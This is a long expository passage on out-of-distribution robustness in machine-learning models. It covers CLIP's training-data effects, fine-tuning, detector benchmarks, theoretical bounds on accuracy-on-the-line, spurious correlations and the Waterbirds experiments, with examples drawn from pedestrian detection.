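CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so its success had several possible explanations. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five: the number of training images, their source, the use of text during training, the use of text prompts at test time, and the matching objective. The earlier experiments with parts of ImageNet had already counted against sheer number. They tested the others as follows:

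1. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one set of models on images with this text, as CLIP does, and another set on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both sets fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP.
2. They took YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP-style training does give effective robustness, and trained a network on the images alone. They then taught it ImageNet's classes using the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one class. This network had 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on the full captions.
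3. They varied the text prompts in over a hundred experiments. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by as much as mixing in random guesses would.
4. They examined networks that had learned from ImageNet with various matching objectives of CLIP's general type, and found little or no effective robustness.

The source of the images was the only factor that made a large difference. Text helped indirectly, because captioned images are easy to collect in great variety and don't need labeling. The experiments are convincing about the effect of the source. Fang and colleagues attribute that effect to the variety of the images, but the evidence for this is weaker, because YFCC-15M differs from ImageNet in many other ways and they did not vary its diversity separately.

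### How further training removes the gain

Developers usually adapt a pre-trained network by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on data for a specific task. Fine-tuning made CLIP less robust. After its developers fitted a new final classifier on ImageNet's training images, CLIP's ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but its average accuracy under natural shifts fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNet-V2, whose makers had copied ImageNet's procedure, but fell by 4.7 points on artistic renditions of objects and by 2.8 points on sketches.

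Andreassen and colleagues followed this process in other networks, measuring effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. In pre-trained networks, it rose to a peak and then declined, and on ImageNet-V2 it had vanished by the end of fine-tuning. Networks trained from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any point. The peak was higher in larger networks and in those pre-trained on larger and more varied datasets.

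Andreassen and colleagues also looked at which images the models classified correctly when their effective robustness peaked. Standard ImageNet models tend to misclassify the same images, and all of them got 4.8% of the test images wrong. A network pretrained on JFT classified 10% of those images correctly, or 237 images, and CLIP about 8%. The extra accuracy therefore came partly from images that every standard model got wrong, which average accuracy alone would not have shown. The researchers inspected all 237 images but could not see what they had in common.

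None of the attempts to preserve the gain in effective robustness worked. One possible explanation for the loss was that the network was forgetting its earlier training. A small network's ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% while it learned CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet images into the new training limited this drop to 6 points but did not improve the network's effective robustness on CIFAR-10.

In *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), however, CLIP models kept a significant part of their robustness after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The method of adaptation also matters. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven methods across six kinds of images, from photographs to quick drawings. OOD robustness was lowest (61%) when only a new final layer was trained, and highest (73%) when the whole network was. A driving company that adapts a general vision model to its own cameras therefore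 has reason to repeat the OOD tests afterward, since accuracy may rise on its own footage while falling on other images.

### An objection to the measure

Effective robustness depends on which test set counts as in-distribution (ID), and that test set differs between models trained on different data. Suppose one pedestrian detector was trained on images of Munich and another on images of Madrid, and an engineer tests both in Lyon. If the ID test uses Munich images, the Madrid detector will probably score poorly on it, so the trend predicts a poor score in Lyon, and an ordinary score there can be mistaken for robustness. If the ID test uses Madrid images instead, the same error favors the Munich detector.

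Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that this happens in practice. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNet-V2 as the OOD test. The YFCC models had higher OOD accuracy than ImageNet models with the same ID accuracy when ImageNet was the ID test, but the order reversed when the ID test set was drawn from YFCC.

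Their remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies, x and y, together:

logit(β(x, y)) = w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b

The weights w_x and w_y and the constant b come from a regression over many models. The trend is now a plane instead of a line, and effective robustness is a model's height above the plane. CLIP models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, had an average effective robustness over four OOD sets of 5.96 points by the old measure and 0.00 by the new one. For YFCC models, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.77.

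A plane has one more adjustable parameter than a line, and Shi and colleagues fitted it to these same models, so some improvement was to be expected. A stricter test is to apply the plane to models not used in the fit. For downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.59 points with the line to 1.30 with the plane, though 7.49 points remained on the artistic renditions. The objection seems largely right.

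This is consistent with the finding that the training data explain CLIP's gain, but it changes how that gain should be interpreted. CLIP was about as accurate on unfamiliar images as one would expect from its accuracy on ImageNet and on images like its own training data. It still beat models trained on ImageNet with equal ImageNet accuracy on sketches and unusual photographs, which is what matters to someone who has to classify such images.

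### Object detectors

Most of this work concerns classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, but a car needs detectors. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COCO-O*, tested more than 100 detectors for the 80 object classes of COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. They gathered 6,782 new images of six kinds: bad weather, paintings, handmade objects, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. The score was mean average precision (mAP), here on a scale from 0 to 100. Fitting a trend to 11 classic detectors gave

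effective robustness = COCO-O score − 0.45 × COCO score

The table shows some of the results. A detector's backbone extracts features from the image, and its neck combines features of different sizes.

| Detector | COCO | COCO-O | Weather images only | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone | 37.4 | 16.4 | 25.1 | −0.41 |
| The same with a NAS-FPN neck | 38.0 | 15.1 | 23.8 | −2.00 |
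| Faster R-CNN with a Swin-T backbone | 42.5 | 21.1 | 34.2 | +1.94 |
| Faster R-CNN with a PVTv2-B2 backbone | 45.6 | 24.9 | 37.8 | +4.33 |
| DETR | 42.0 | 17.1 | 30.0 | −1.82 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 18.5 | 30.2 | −1.49 |

Better backbones lifted detectors above the trend, while new necks and heads (the parts that produce the boxes and labels) did little. The two DETR models, which use a transformer to output a set of boxes directly, fell below the trend. Deformable DETR was only 1.1 points behind the best detector in the table on COCO, but 7.6 points behind it in bad weather.

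Data mattered here as well. Pre-training the backbone on the larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, raised the first detector's effective robustness from −0.41 to +1.20. EVA, a very large model with extensive pre-training, ranked first. ViTDet-H, the most robust detector without extra data, reached +7.9, so design and size can also contribute a good deal. The scores for the strongest detectors are less certain than the others because they depend on extending a line fitted to 11 older detectors.

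Mao and colleagues warn that the large models' training data may have included cartoons and sketches. In *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors*, Chhipa, De and colleagues (2024) tested OWL-ViT, YOLO-World and Grounding DINO, three detectors that accept any object name as text and learn from large collections of captioned images. All three also lost substantial accuracy under shift.

### Language models

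Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that training data determines which trend a model follows in language models too, using curves that relate loss on general text to loss on test questions. Even removing duplicate documents from one dataset shifted the curve slightly, while changing the model's size, the length of text it processes at once, or the learning rate had almost no effect.

Plotting models' loss on one kind of text against their loss on another shows how far training on the first helps with the second. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 models on each of six datasets, some mostly English and one entirely code. As models trained on English web pages improved on such pages, their loss on code fell too, but by less and less. The fitted curves suggest that even with unlimited English text, these models would do much worse on code than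 models trained on it.

On many sets of test questions, by contrast, each further reduction in training loss brought a larger reduction in test loss. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that such questions resemble a rare part of the training data, which models learn only when they are large or have trained for a long time. If so, performance on rare material can lag behind average performance and then catch up quickly. This hypothesis is about text, and they measured average loss rather than individual mistakes, but it describes one way further ordinary improvement could eventually reduce tail errors.

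### What is out of distribution for a model trained on the web?

A sketch of a banana is out of distribution for a network trained on ImageNet photographs, but it may not be for CLIP, which was trained on images from the web, where sketches are common. Shi and colleagues' remedy requires a test set from each model's own training source, and outsiders cannot build one when the training data are private. Without it, they cannot measure the model's ID error, so they cannot judge whether its OOD error is surprising.

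The models may be more robust simply because they saw the test images during training. CLIP's developers searched its training data for near-copies of images from 35 test sets and found a median overlap of 2.2%, which rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this more strongly by removing every training image that was more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own images were, then training new models on the rest. These models lost little accuracy and remained far more robust than ImageNet models of equal ImageNet accuracy, so close matches do not explain most of the gain. The remaining images may still have included many sketches and paintings, so the models could have benefited from seeing other pictures of the same general kind.

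CLIP's results on handwritten digits suggest that exposure to similar images in training matters a great deal. CLIP read digitally rendered text well, but on MNIST, a very easy test of handwritten digit recognition, it got only 88% right, less than a simple statistical model working directly on the pixels. When CLIP's developers searched its training data, they found almost no images resembling MNIST digits. They concluded that CLIP mostly sidesteps the problem of unfamiliar inputs by training on so much data that everything might become "effectively in-distribution", a hope they called naive.

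The experiments with digits and computer code both suggest that broad exposure accounts for much of what looks like robustness. For a driving company, the contents of the training data therefore matter as much as the quantity. Web data probably include many images of people lying down, on beaches and sofas, but few such images taken from the front of a moving car. None of these experiments shows how much training on the first kind of image improves performance on the second.

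## Mathematical accounts of when the two error rates move together

In the benchmark studies, models' two error rates fell close to a line on some shifts and were scattered on others, with no reliable way to predict which. Theorists state assumptions about the data and the models, then derive how the two error rates must be related. Their data are far simpler than photographs, so the theorems cannot establish how a real pedestrian detector will behave. But they show which assumptions a line depends on, and an engineer can ask whether a particular shift meets them.

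### A bound from the distance between distributions

The oldest result limits how far apart a network's two accuracies can be. With P and Q again as the training source and the new source, it is

|acc_P(f) − acc_Q(f)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. Since "the network f answers correctly" is itself an event, its probabilities under P and Q differ by at most TV.

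If the distance is 0.02, a network with 95% ID accuracy must have an OOD accuracy between 93% and 97%. The shifts that worry engineers are usually much larger. For example, foggy images are easy to tell from clear ones, so the event "the image is foggy" has a probability near 0 under P and near 1 under Q. The distance is then close to 1, and the bound allows any OOD accuracy from 0% to 100%. Across networks, OOD accuracy could therefore increase with ID accuracy, decrease with it, or be unrelated to it.

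Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, tightened the bound by counting only the differences that matter to the classifiers under consideration. If H is the set of classifiers that training could produce, then for every f in H

OOD error ≤ ID error + ½ D(P, Q) + λ

To find ½ D, take any two classifiers in H and compare how often they disagree on inputs from P with how often they disagree on inputs from Q. The largest such difference over all pairs is ½ D. The last term, λ, is the combined ID and OOD error of the classifier h* that does best on both sources together. The argument runs as follows:

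1. On inputs from Q, f can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where f and h* disagree.
2. They disagree on inputs from Q at most ½ D more often than on inputs from P.
3. On inputs from P they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so at most as often as their two ID errors added together.

Adding these up gives the bound. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both sources, so training on P alone cannot be expected to produce one that works on Q. Ben-David and colleagues also showed how to estimate a distance of this kind without labels, by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart. Modern networks run into the earlier difficulty again, because if a network can easily separate foggy images from clear ones, the distance is near its maximum.

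Miller and colleagues point out that such bounds can determine OOD accuracy precisely only when it is nearly equal to ID accuracy. Some ImageNet models lost 14 points on the rebuilt test set, so the distance between the original and rebuilt sets must be roughly 0.14 or more. Under the bound, a model with 80% accuracy on the original set could then score anywhere from 66% to 94% on the rebuilt one. But the models' accuracies on the rebuilt set stayed within about a point of the probit line, much closer than the bound can explain.

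The bound is weak at low error rates too, because the distance is added to the error. With a distance of only 0.01, a detector with an ID error of 0.1% could have an OOD error of 1.1%, eleven times as high. The distance would have to be 0.001 or less for the bound to guarantee that the error at most doubles.

### A theorem for two Gaussian classes

Explaining the line takes stronger assumptions. Miller and colleagues proved that one must appear, or nearly so, in an artificial problem with two classes:

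- The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
- The input x is a list of d numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with mean yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. The two classes are thus round clouds of points centered on μ and −μ.
- Under the shift, μ becomes αμ + βΔ and σ becomes γσ. The number α moves the clouds closer together or further apart, γ makes them tighter or more diffuse, and β is the distance that their centers move in a random direction Δ.
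- The classifier multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the total. The list of weights is θ.

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

| Φ⁻¹(acc_Q) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_P) | ≤ (β / γσ) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

On the probit scale, every such classifier therefore lies close to a line with slope α/γ, and the bound on its deviation from that line shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. With β = 0.5 and γ = σ = 1, there is a 95% probability that the deviation is at most 0.14 for inputs of 100 numbers and at most 0.004 for inputs of 100,000 numbers.

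The probit of the ID accuracy is θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖), where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. Substituting the shifted values multiplies this by α/γ and adds a term proportional to the cosine of the angle between θ and Δ. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so that cosine is typically about 1/√d and the added term is close to zero, which leaves the OOD probit nearly proportional to the ID probit. In a simulation with 100,000 dimensions, linear classifiers followed the predicted line, and so did nearest-neighbor classifiers, which the theorem does not cover.

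A straight line on the probit scale does not mean a fixed ratio between the error rates. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, the slope is 0.7, and a model exactly on the line has these errors:

| ID error | OOD error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 2.5 |
| 1% | 5.2% | 5.2 |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 15 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.044% | about 440 |

At this slope, cutting the ID error a hundredfold cuts the OOD error only about tenfold. A company could improve its detector for years and stay exactly on the line while its OOD error became an ever larger multiple of its ID error. The last row is an extrapolation, because the benchmark studies did not measure the trend at error rates nearly as low as driving requires, and the line may bend before it reaches them.

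This result depends on the assumption that the direction of the shift is independent of the classifier's weights. If an adversary chooses Δ after seeing the classifiers, the extra term need not be small and the relation between the two accuracies can be highly non-linear. The assumption can also fail in a way that helps the model. A network pre-trained on other data may already have learned something about the shifted inputs, which would put it above the line, as happened with CLIP.

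Fog comes fairly close to meeting the premise, since it forms regardless of what a detector has learned. Losing a cue that is peculiar to the training data does not meet it, because training gives weight to the cue for being useful on that data. A shift that removes the cue therefore changes the inputs along a direction that the network has learned to rely on.

The theorem also assumes that the clouds keep the same shape. Photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, and a classifier may rely heavily on directions in which the training data hardly vary. Adding equal noise in every direction hurts that classifier more than others with the same ID accuracy. This is a likely reason why plain Gaussian noise broke the linear trend on CIFAR-10, while noise that varied most in the same directions as the images largely restored it.

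### Similar models and similar distributions

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, by Mania and Sra, makes two assumptions about which inputs different models get right, and none about the shape of the data. The first is that a better model rarely misses what a worse model gets right. In every pair drawn from 66 ImageNet models, the better model missed fewer than 9% of the images while the worse one got them right, and in 76% of pairs this share was below 5%. The second assumption is that the shift does not greatly change how often each combination of right and wrong answers occurs.

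The reason this produces a line is easiest to see when each better model gets right everything the worse ones do. Three such models might have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. The middle model gets right 10% of images that the worst one misses, and the best gets right another 10% that both others miss. A shift makes each of these two groups of images more or less common. If both groups change by the same factor, the two gaps in accuracy stay equal to each other and the three points stay on a straight line.

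Neither assumption is enough without the other, as two examples from the paper demonstrate. All accuracies are in percent.

| | ID accuracies | OOD accuracies | Middle model's distance from the line through the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly ordered models, large shift | 60, 70, 80 | 50, 90, 90 | 20 points |
| Models that err independently, small shift | 60, 70, 80 | 64.6, 57.3, 82.6 | 16.3 points |
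| Perfectly ordered models, small shift | 60, 70, 80 | various | at most 5.5 points |

"Small" here means as small as the shift from ImageNet to its rebuilt test set. Allowing the better model to miss up to 5% of images that the worse model gets right raises the limit in the last row to 8.4 points. Drawing the line between the points instead of through two of them halves these distances.

This account may also explain why some models depart from the trend. Mania and Sra guessed that CLIP did so because its mistakes were unlike those of earlier models. Andreassen and colleagues later found that CLIP got some images right that every standard model got wrong, which fits that guess.

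There are two reasons to be cautious about applying the result to driving. The ImageNet models had accuracies between 21% and 83%, and Mania and Sra do not know why models are so similar, so more accurate models might be less alike. The second assumption also allows rare errors to become much more common. The version that fits ImageNet includes an allowance of 0.8 percentage points, so a combination of mistakes that almost never occurs on ordinary images could occur on 0.8% of the new ones without violating the assumption. On CIFAR-10, the rare combinations changed the most. To cover all of them, the assumption had to allow a combination's frequency to grow to 2.7 times its original value plus two percentage points, though only combinations with a frequency of 3% or less needed an allowance that large.

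### When agreement follows accuracy

The method for estimating OOD accuracy without labels also requires agreement between networks to follow the same line as their accuracy. *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025) studies why this happens in the two-cloud problem. It starts with shifts that change only α and γ, under which the accuracies of all linear classifiers lie exactly on a line. Under extra conditions, the agreement between linear classifiers follows the same line, although earlier experiments had suggested that this was true only of neural networks.

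How often two classifiers agree depends on each one's accuracy and on how closely their weights align. Agreement follows the accuracy line only if the alignment is weak, and a larger shift requires weaker alignment. Baek and colleagues modeled each trained classifier as a mixture of the best possible classifier and a random direction. In high dimensions the random parts are nearly perpendicular, so the alignment is predictable and usually within the required range. If most of the variation in the data lies in a few directions, the alignment varies widely from pair to pair and the agreement points scatter.

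Real images gave a similar result. The researchers trained linear classifiers on features that a CLIP model had extracted from CIFAR-10, then tested them on 19 kinds of corrupted image. Under fog, the R² was 0.99 for both accuracy and agreement. Under Gaussian noise, it was 0.93 for accuracy but 0.78 for agreement. Six corruptions showed a marked gap of this kind, and in all six the variation in the features was concentrated in fewer directions. On such shifts, a user who saw the weaker correlation in agreement might reject an accuracy estimate that would have been roughly right.

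The opposite mistake, in which agreement falls on a line but accuracy does not, is more dangerous because the user trusts a bad estimate. Baek and colleagues proved that when a classifier falls below the accuracy line, much of its deviation must reappear in the agreement of some pair of classifiers. If the slope is 0.8, the best classifier has 97.7% ID accuracy, and the one furthest off the line has 84.1%, their formula implies that at least 83% of the deviation carries over to agreement. The guarantee is incomplete because it covers only one of three parts of the total deviation in agreement, and the other two could in principle offset that part.

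### A cue that weakens or reverses

An invented example with two cues shows how higher ID accuracy can mean lower OOD accuracy. A network has to decide whether an object is a person (y = +1) or a road sign (y = −1). The core cue is shape, a number x₁ drawn from a normal distribution with mean y and variance 1. The second cue is color, a number x₂ with mean s·y and variance 1, which is high for dark clothing and low for yellow. The network answers with the sign of x₁ + w·x₂, where w is the weight it gives to color. Its accuracy is

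Φ( (1 + s·w) / √(1 + w²) )

In training, where signs are yellow and people are not, color is as informative as shape and s = +1. If some people wear yellow raincoats, s might fall to +0.5. It is 0 if color no longer separates people from signs at all, and −1 at a construction site where the workers wear yellow and the signs are dark.

| Weight on color | Training, s = +1 | Weakened, s = +0.5 | Uninformative, s = 0 | Reversed, s = −1 |
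|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 85.6% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

When the cue reverses, models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy, and the model with the best ID accuracy does no better than guessing on OOD data. This relationship is called accuracy on the inverse line. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports inverse trends in real data and likewise attributes them to patterns that are predictive in one distribution but misleading in the other.

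When the cue weakens to half its strength, both networks that use color still beat the one that ignores it, though the network with the heavier weight now does slightly worse than the one with the lighter weight. A weight of 1 does worse than ignoring color once s drops below about 0.41, and a weight of 0.5 does worse once s drops below about 0.24.

The same example can produce the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues observed. Weights of 0.8 and 1.25 both give an ID accuracy of 92.0%, but when the cue is reversed, the OOD accuracies are 56% and 44%. The ID data give no reason to prefer either model, a situation known as underspecification.

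Collecting more images from the same source would not help, because the best weight for those images is 1. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar simulation, in which a model predicts a number from one stable cue and one whose sign flips after training. The mean squared error after the flip was about 18 times the training error, and the ratio did not shrink as the training set grew.

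### Do benchmarks with a line test for misleading cues?

A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the right answer that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. Researchers in domain generalization, the study of how models perform on data from new sources, have devised many training methods meant to keep models from relying on such links. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared such methods on seven datasets. Ordinary training, which minimizes the average error on the training data, performed as well as the best of them when carefully implemented. Together with accuracy on the line, this result suggested that spurious correlations do little harm in practice.

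In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) blame the datasets instead. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on a spurious cue, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier version, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), describes the condition in words: the cue's link to the answer is reversed, or its signal becomes weak enough relative to the noise. The last two columns of the table above show these cases. In the column for a half-strength cue, a network that uses color still beats one that ignores it, so a test set of that kind would give higher scores to networks with the reliance it was meant to detect.

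Salaudeen and colleagues found accuracy on the line in most of the leading OOD datasets they examined. They call these datasets misspecified, meaning that researchers cannot use them to tell whether a method protects against spurious correlations. To create better tests, they recommend looking for outside events that changed the data, such as a pandemic.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognize collapsed lungs in X-rays that had learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Undiagnosed patients don't have the tube yet, so the model could miss the people who most need a diagnosis.

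One possible reply is that benchmarks where the two error rates follow a line represent the shifts that models usually meet. Miller and colleagues found such lines on rebuilt test sets and on satellite and wildlife images, where the shifts came from real uses. If most cues weaken in a new place and few reverse, a benchmark selected for its lack of a line would exaggerate the danger. Even the Stanford HAI article acknowledges that ordinary benchmarking works well most of the time. This reply is much stronger for someone who wants good average performance than for someone worried about deaths, because reversals can be the main cause of fatal mistakes even if they are rare.

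A line is also weaker evidence that the cues are harmless than it may appear. In the two-cue example, suppose several networks all give color a weight of 1 but differ in how clearly they detect shape, so that x₁ has mean k·y, with k equal to 1, 2 or 3. In use, the relation between color and the label is reversed.

| Clarity of shape, k | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | OOD accuracy if the network ignored color |
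|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 98.3% | 76.0% | 97.7% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 92.1% | 99.9% |

On the probit scale, these three networks lie exactly on a rising line with slope 1, even though the color cue has reversed completely and each network would do better without it. The line appears because the networks differ in skill but not in how much they rely on color. Whether a reversed cue spoils the line therefore depends on the models plotted as well as the shift. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that pooling different kinds of OOD input can also produce a rising trend.

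### What an average says about a small group

Even without any shift, a model with high average accuracy can do unacceptably badly on certain subgroups, as *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes, and simple arithmetic shows how badly. Let a group make up a share p of all inputs, and let the error be g on the group and r on everything else. The average error is

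e = p·g + (1 − p)·r

Since r cannot be negative, p·g cannot exceed e. The group's error can therefore be as high as e/p, or 100% if e/p is greater than 1.

Suppose that a detector has an average error of 0.1% and that one person in 10,000 in its images is lying in the road. Then e/p is 10, so the average error places no limit on the error for this group. The detector could miss every person lying in the road, and those misses would make up only a tenth of its errors. A second detector that finds all of them but has an average error of 0.15% would look worse on any ordinary benchmark. The average error would have to be 0.001% or lower to guarantee, on its own, that a detector misses no more than 10% of the people lying in the road.

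A slight change in the mix of inputs can expose such a weakness. If the first detector misses everyone lying in the road, and their share of the inputs rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100, its error rises from 0.1% to 1.09%. The total variation distance of this shift is only 0.0099, and the increase in error is almost the largest the classical bound allows.

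## Experiments that plant a misleading cue in the training data

In principle, a detector could miss every person lying in the road and still have an average error of 0.1%. To test whether trained networks really fail this way, researchers build a dataset in which an irrelevant cue usually agrees with the correct label, train a network on it in the ordinary way, and measure its accuracy separately on images where the cue and the label disagree. They know exactly which images those are because they planted the cue themselves.

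### Waterbirds

The best-known dataset of this kind is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or forest. The network has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, which gives four groups of very different sizes:

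| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The test set splits each type of bird equally between the backgrounds so that it contains enough examples of the rare combinations. To compute average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training data, so the average estimates ID accuracy.

After careful tuning, ordinary training produced a network with 97.0% average accuracy but only 63.7% on its worst group. That group's errors barely lower the average because waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training data.

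Group DRO (short for distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

Here L_g(θ) is the average loss of a network with weights θ on training images from group g. During training, the algorithm continually shifts emphasis toward the groups with the highest loss. The worst group's error fell from 36.3% to 8.6%, but the average error more than doubled, from 3.0% to 6.5%.

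Group DRO helped much less when the network could fit every training image perfectly, because the loss on every training group was already close to zero. It worked best when something prevented a perfect fit, such as a strong penalty on large weights or stopping after one pass through the data. The table gives test accuracies in percent.

| | Ordinary training: average | Worst group | Group DRO: average | Worst group |
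|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect fit | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| One pass | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |

The two networks in the last row have nearly the same average accuracy, but one classifies 6.7% of its worst group correctly and the other 86.0%. Among the three networks with ordinary training, however, worst-group accuracy rises with average accuracy, so someone who compared only those three would conclude that the two move together.

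### Why networks use a cue they don't need

In the earlier two-cue calculation, shape alone identified only 84% of objects, so a network could do better by also using color. On Waterbirds, the bird always determines the label, so a network could in principle ignore the background. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, identify two reasons why networks still use cues they don't need. They prove both for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, and look for the same effects in neural networks.

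What they call geometric skew arises because fitting many examples takes larger weights than fitting a few. Suppose the cue adds w to the score for the correct label when it agrees with that label and subtracts w when it disagrees. Suppose also that training finds the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1. The true features then have to contribute at least 1 − w for the majority, where the cue agrees, and at least 1 + w for the minority. Making the task easier for thousands of majority examples shrinks the weights more than making it harder for a few minority examples enlarges them, so the classifier gives the cue some weight.

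The size of w depends on a ratio r. Its numerator is the size of the weights that would fit the minority using only the true features, and its denominator is the size that would fit all the examples that way. The theorem states that

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, w is at least 0.6, so a majority example with a score of exactly 1 falls to −0.2 or lower when its cue flips, and the classifier gets it wrong. If the minority is as hard to fit as the whole dataset, r is 1 and w cannot be above zero.

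Statistical skew comes from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps. At the start of training, all examples count about equally. If the cue agrees with the label in a fraction p of them, the first step raises the cue's weight in proportion to 2p − 1. When p is 0.95, this is 0.9, compared with 1 for an equally strong feature that always agrees. Later steps could undo this increase, but they shrink as the loss falls. The cue's influence relative to the true features declines only about as fast as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so the influence that remains after 1,000 steps would take until about step 1,000,000 to halve.

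To isolate statistical skew, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, one with a cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Duplicates don't change which weights fit the data, so they added no geometric skew, but the networks still came to rely more on the cue. Near-identical frames in driving footage may have a similar effect.

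A person checking the data may not be able to see the cue. In another experiment, most photographs of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, regardless of the animal. Giving all the test photographs a green tint cut accuracy by about 20% or more. The researchers traced the drop to a hidden link between the label and the difference between two color channels.

An older explanation is that networks prefer simple features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) revisited it in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Their images had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder, such as a car or a truck, in the bottom half, which determined the label. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks relied on the digit alone and scored 0% on the worst group, where the halves disagreed. When it matched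 in 95% or 99% of images, they also learned the harder feature. A preference for simple features cannot be the whole explanation, because the two skews can arise even when the true feature is as simple as the cue.

### Networks often learn the true feature but underuse it

A network that misclassifies waterbirds in a forest may never have learned what waterbirds look like, or it may have learned this but relied more on the background. To distinguish the two, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background was a weaker or stronger cue, then tested them on images with the background replaced by plain gray.

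| Training birds on their usual background | Worst-group accuracy, normal backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, gray backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

All three networks recognized the birds about equally well once the background was removed, so most of the extra errors in the second and third rows came from the background, not from birds that were hard to recognize. This is clear evidence that a network with good average performance can still have a separate cause of failure, as the second view of severe mistakes holds. The background usually helps on ordinary images, so errors on those images are a poor guide to how much harm it can do.

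The researchers then tried to correct the networks by replacing only the final layer, which turns the features a network has extracted into an answer. They trained the new layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, about as high as with group DRO, and average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

This remedy has limits. The Waterbirds networks had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many images of birds, so they may have learned the relevant features from it. Networks without such pre-training gave similar results on the digit images, except when the digit always matched the label and the bottom half showed a car or a truck. Retraining the last layer also did little to reduce reliance on texture. When an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another, an ordinary ImageNet network classifies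 it by shape 21% of the time. Retraining only the last layer on images with misleading textures raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81%.

### Curved and falling trends

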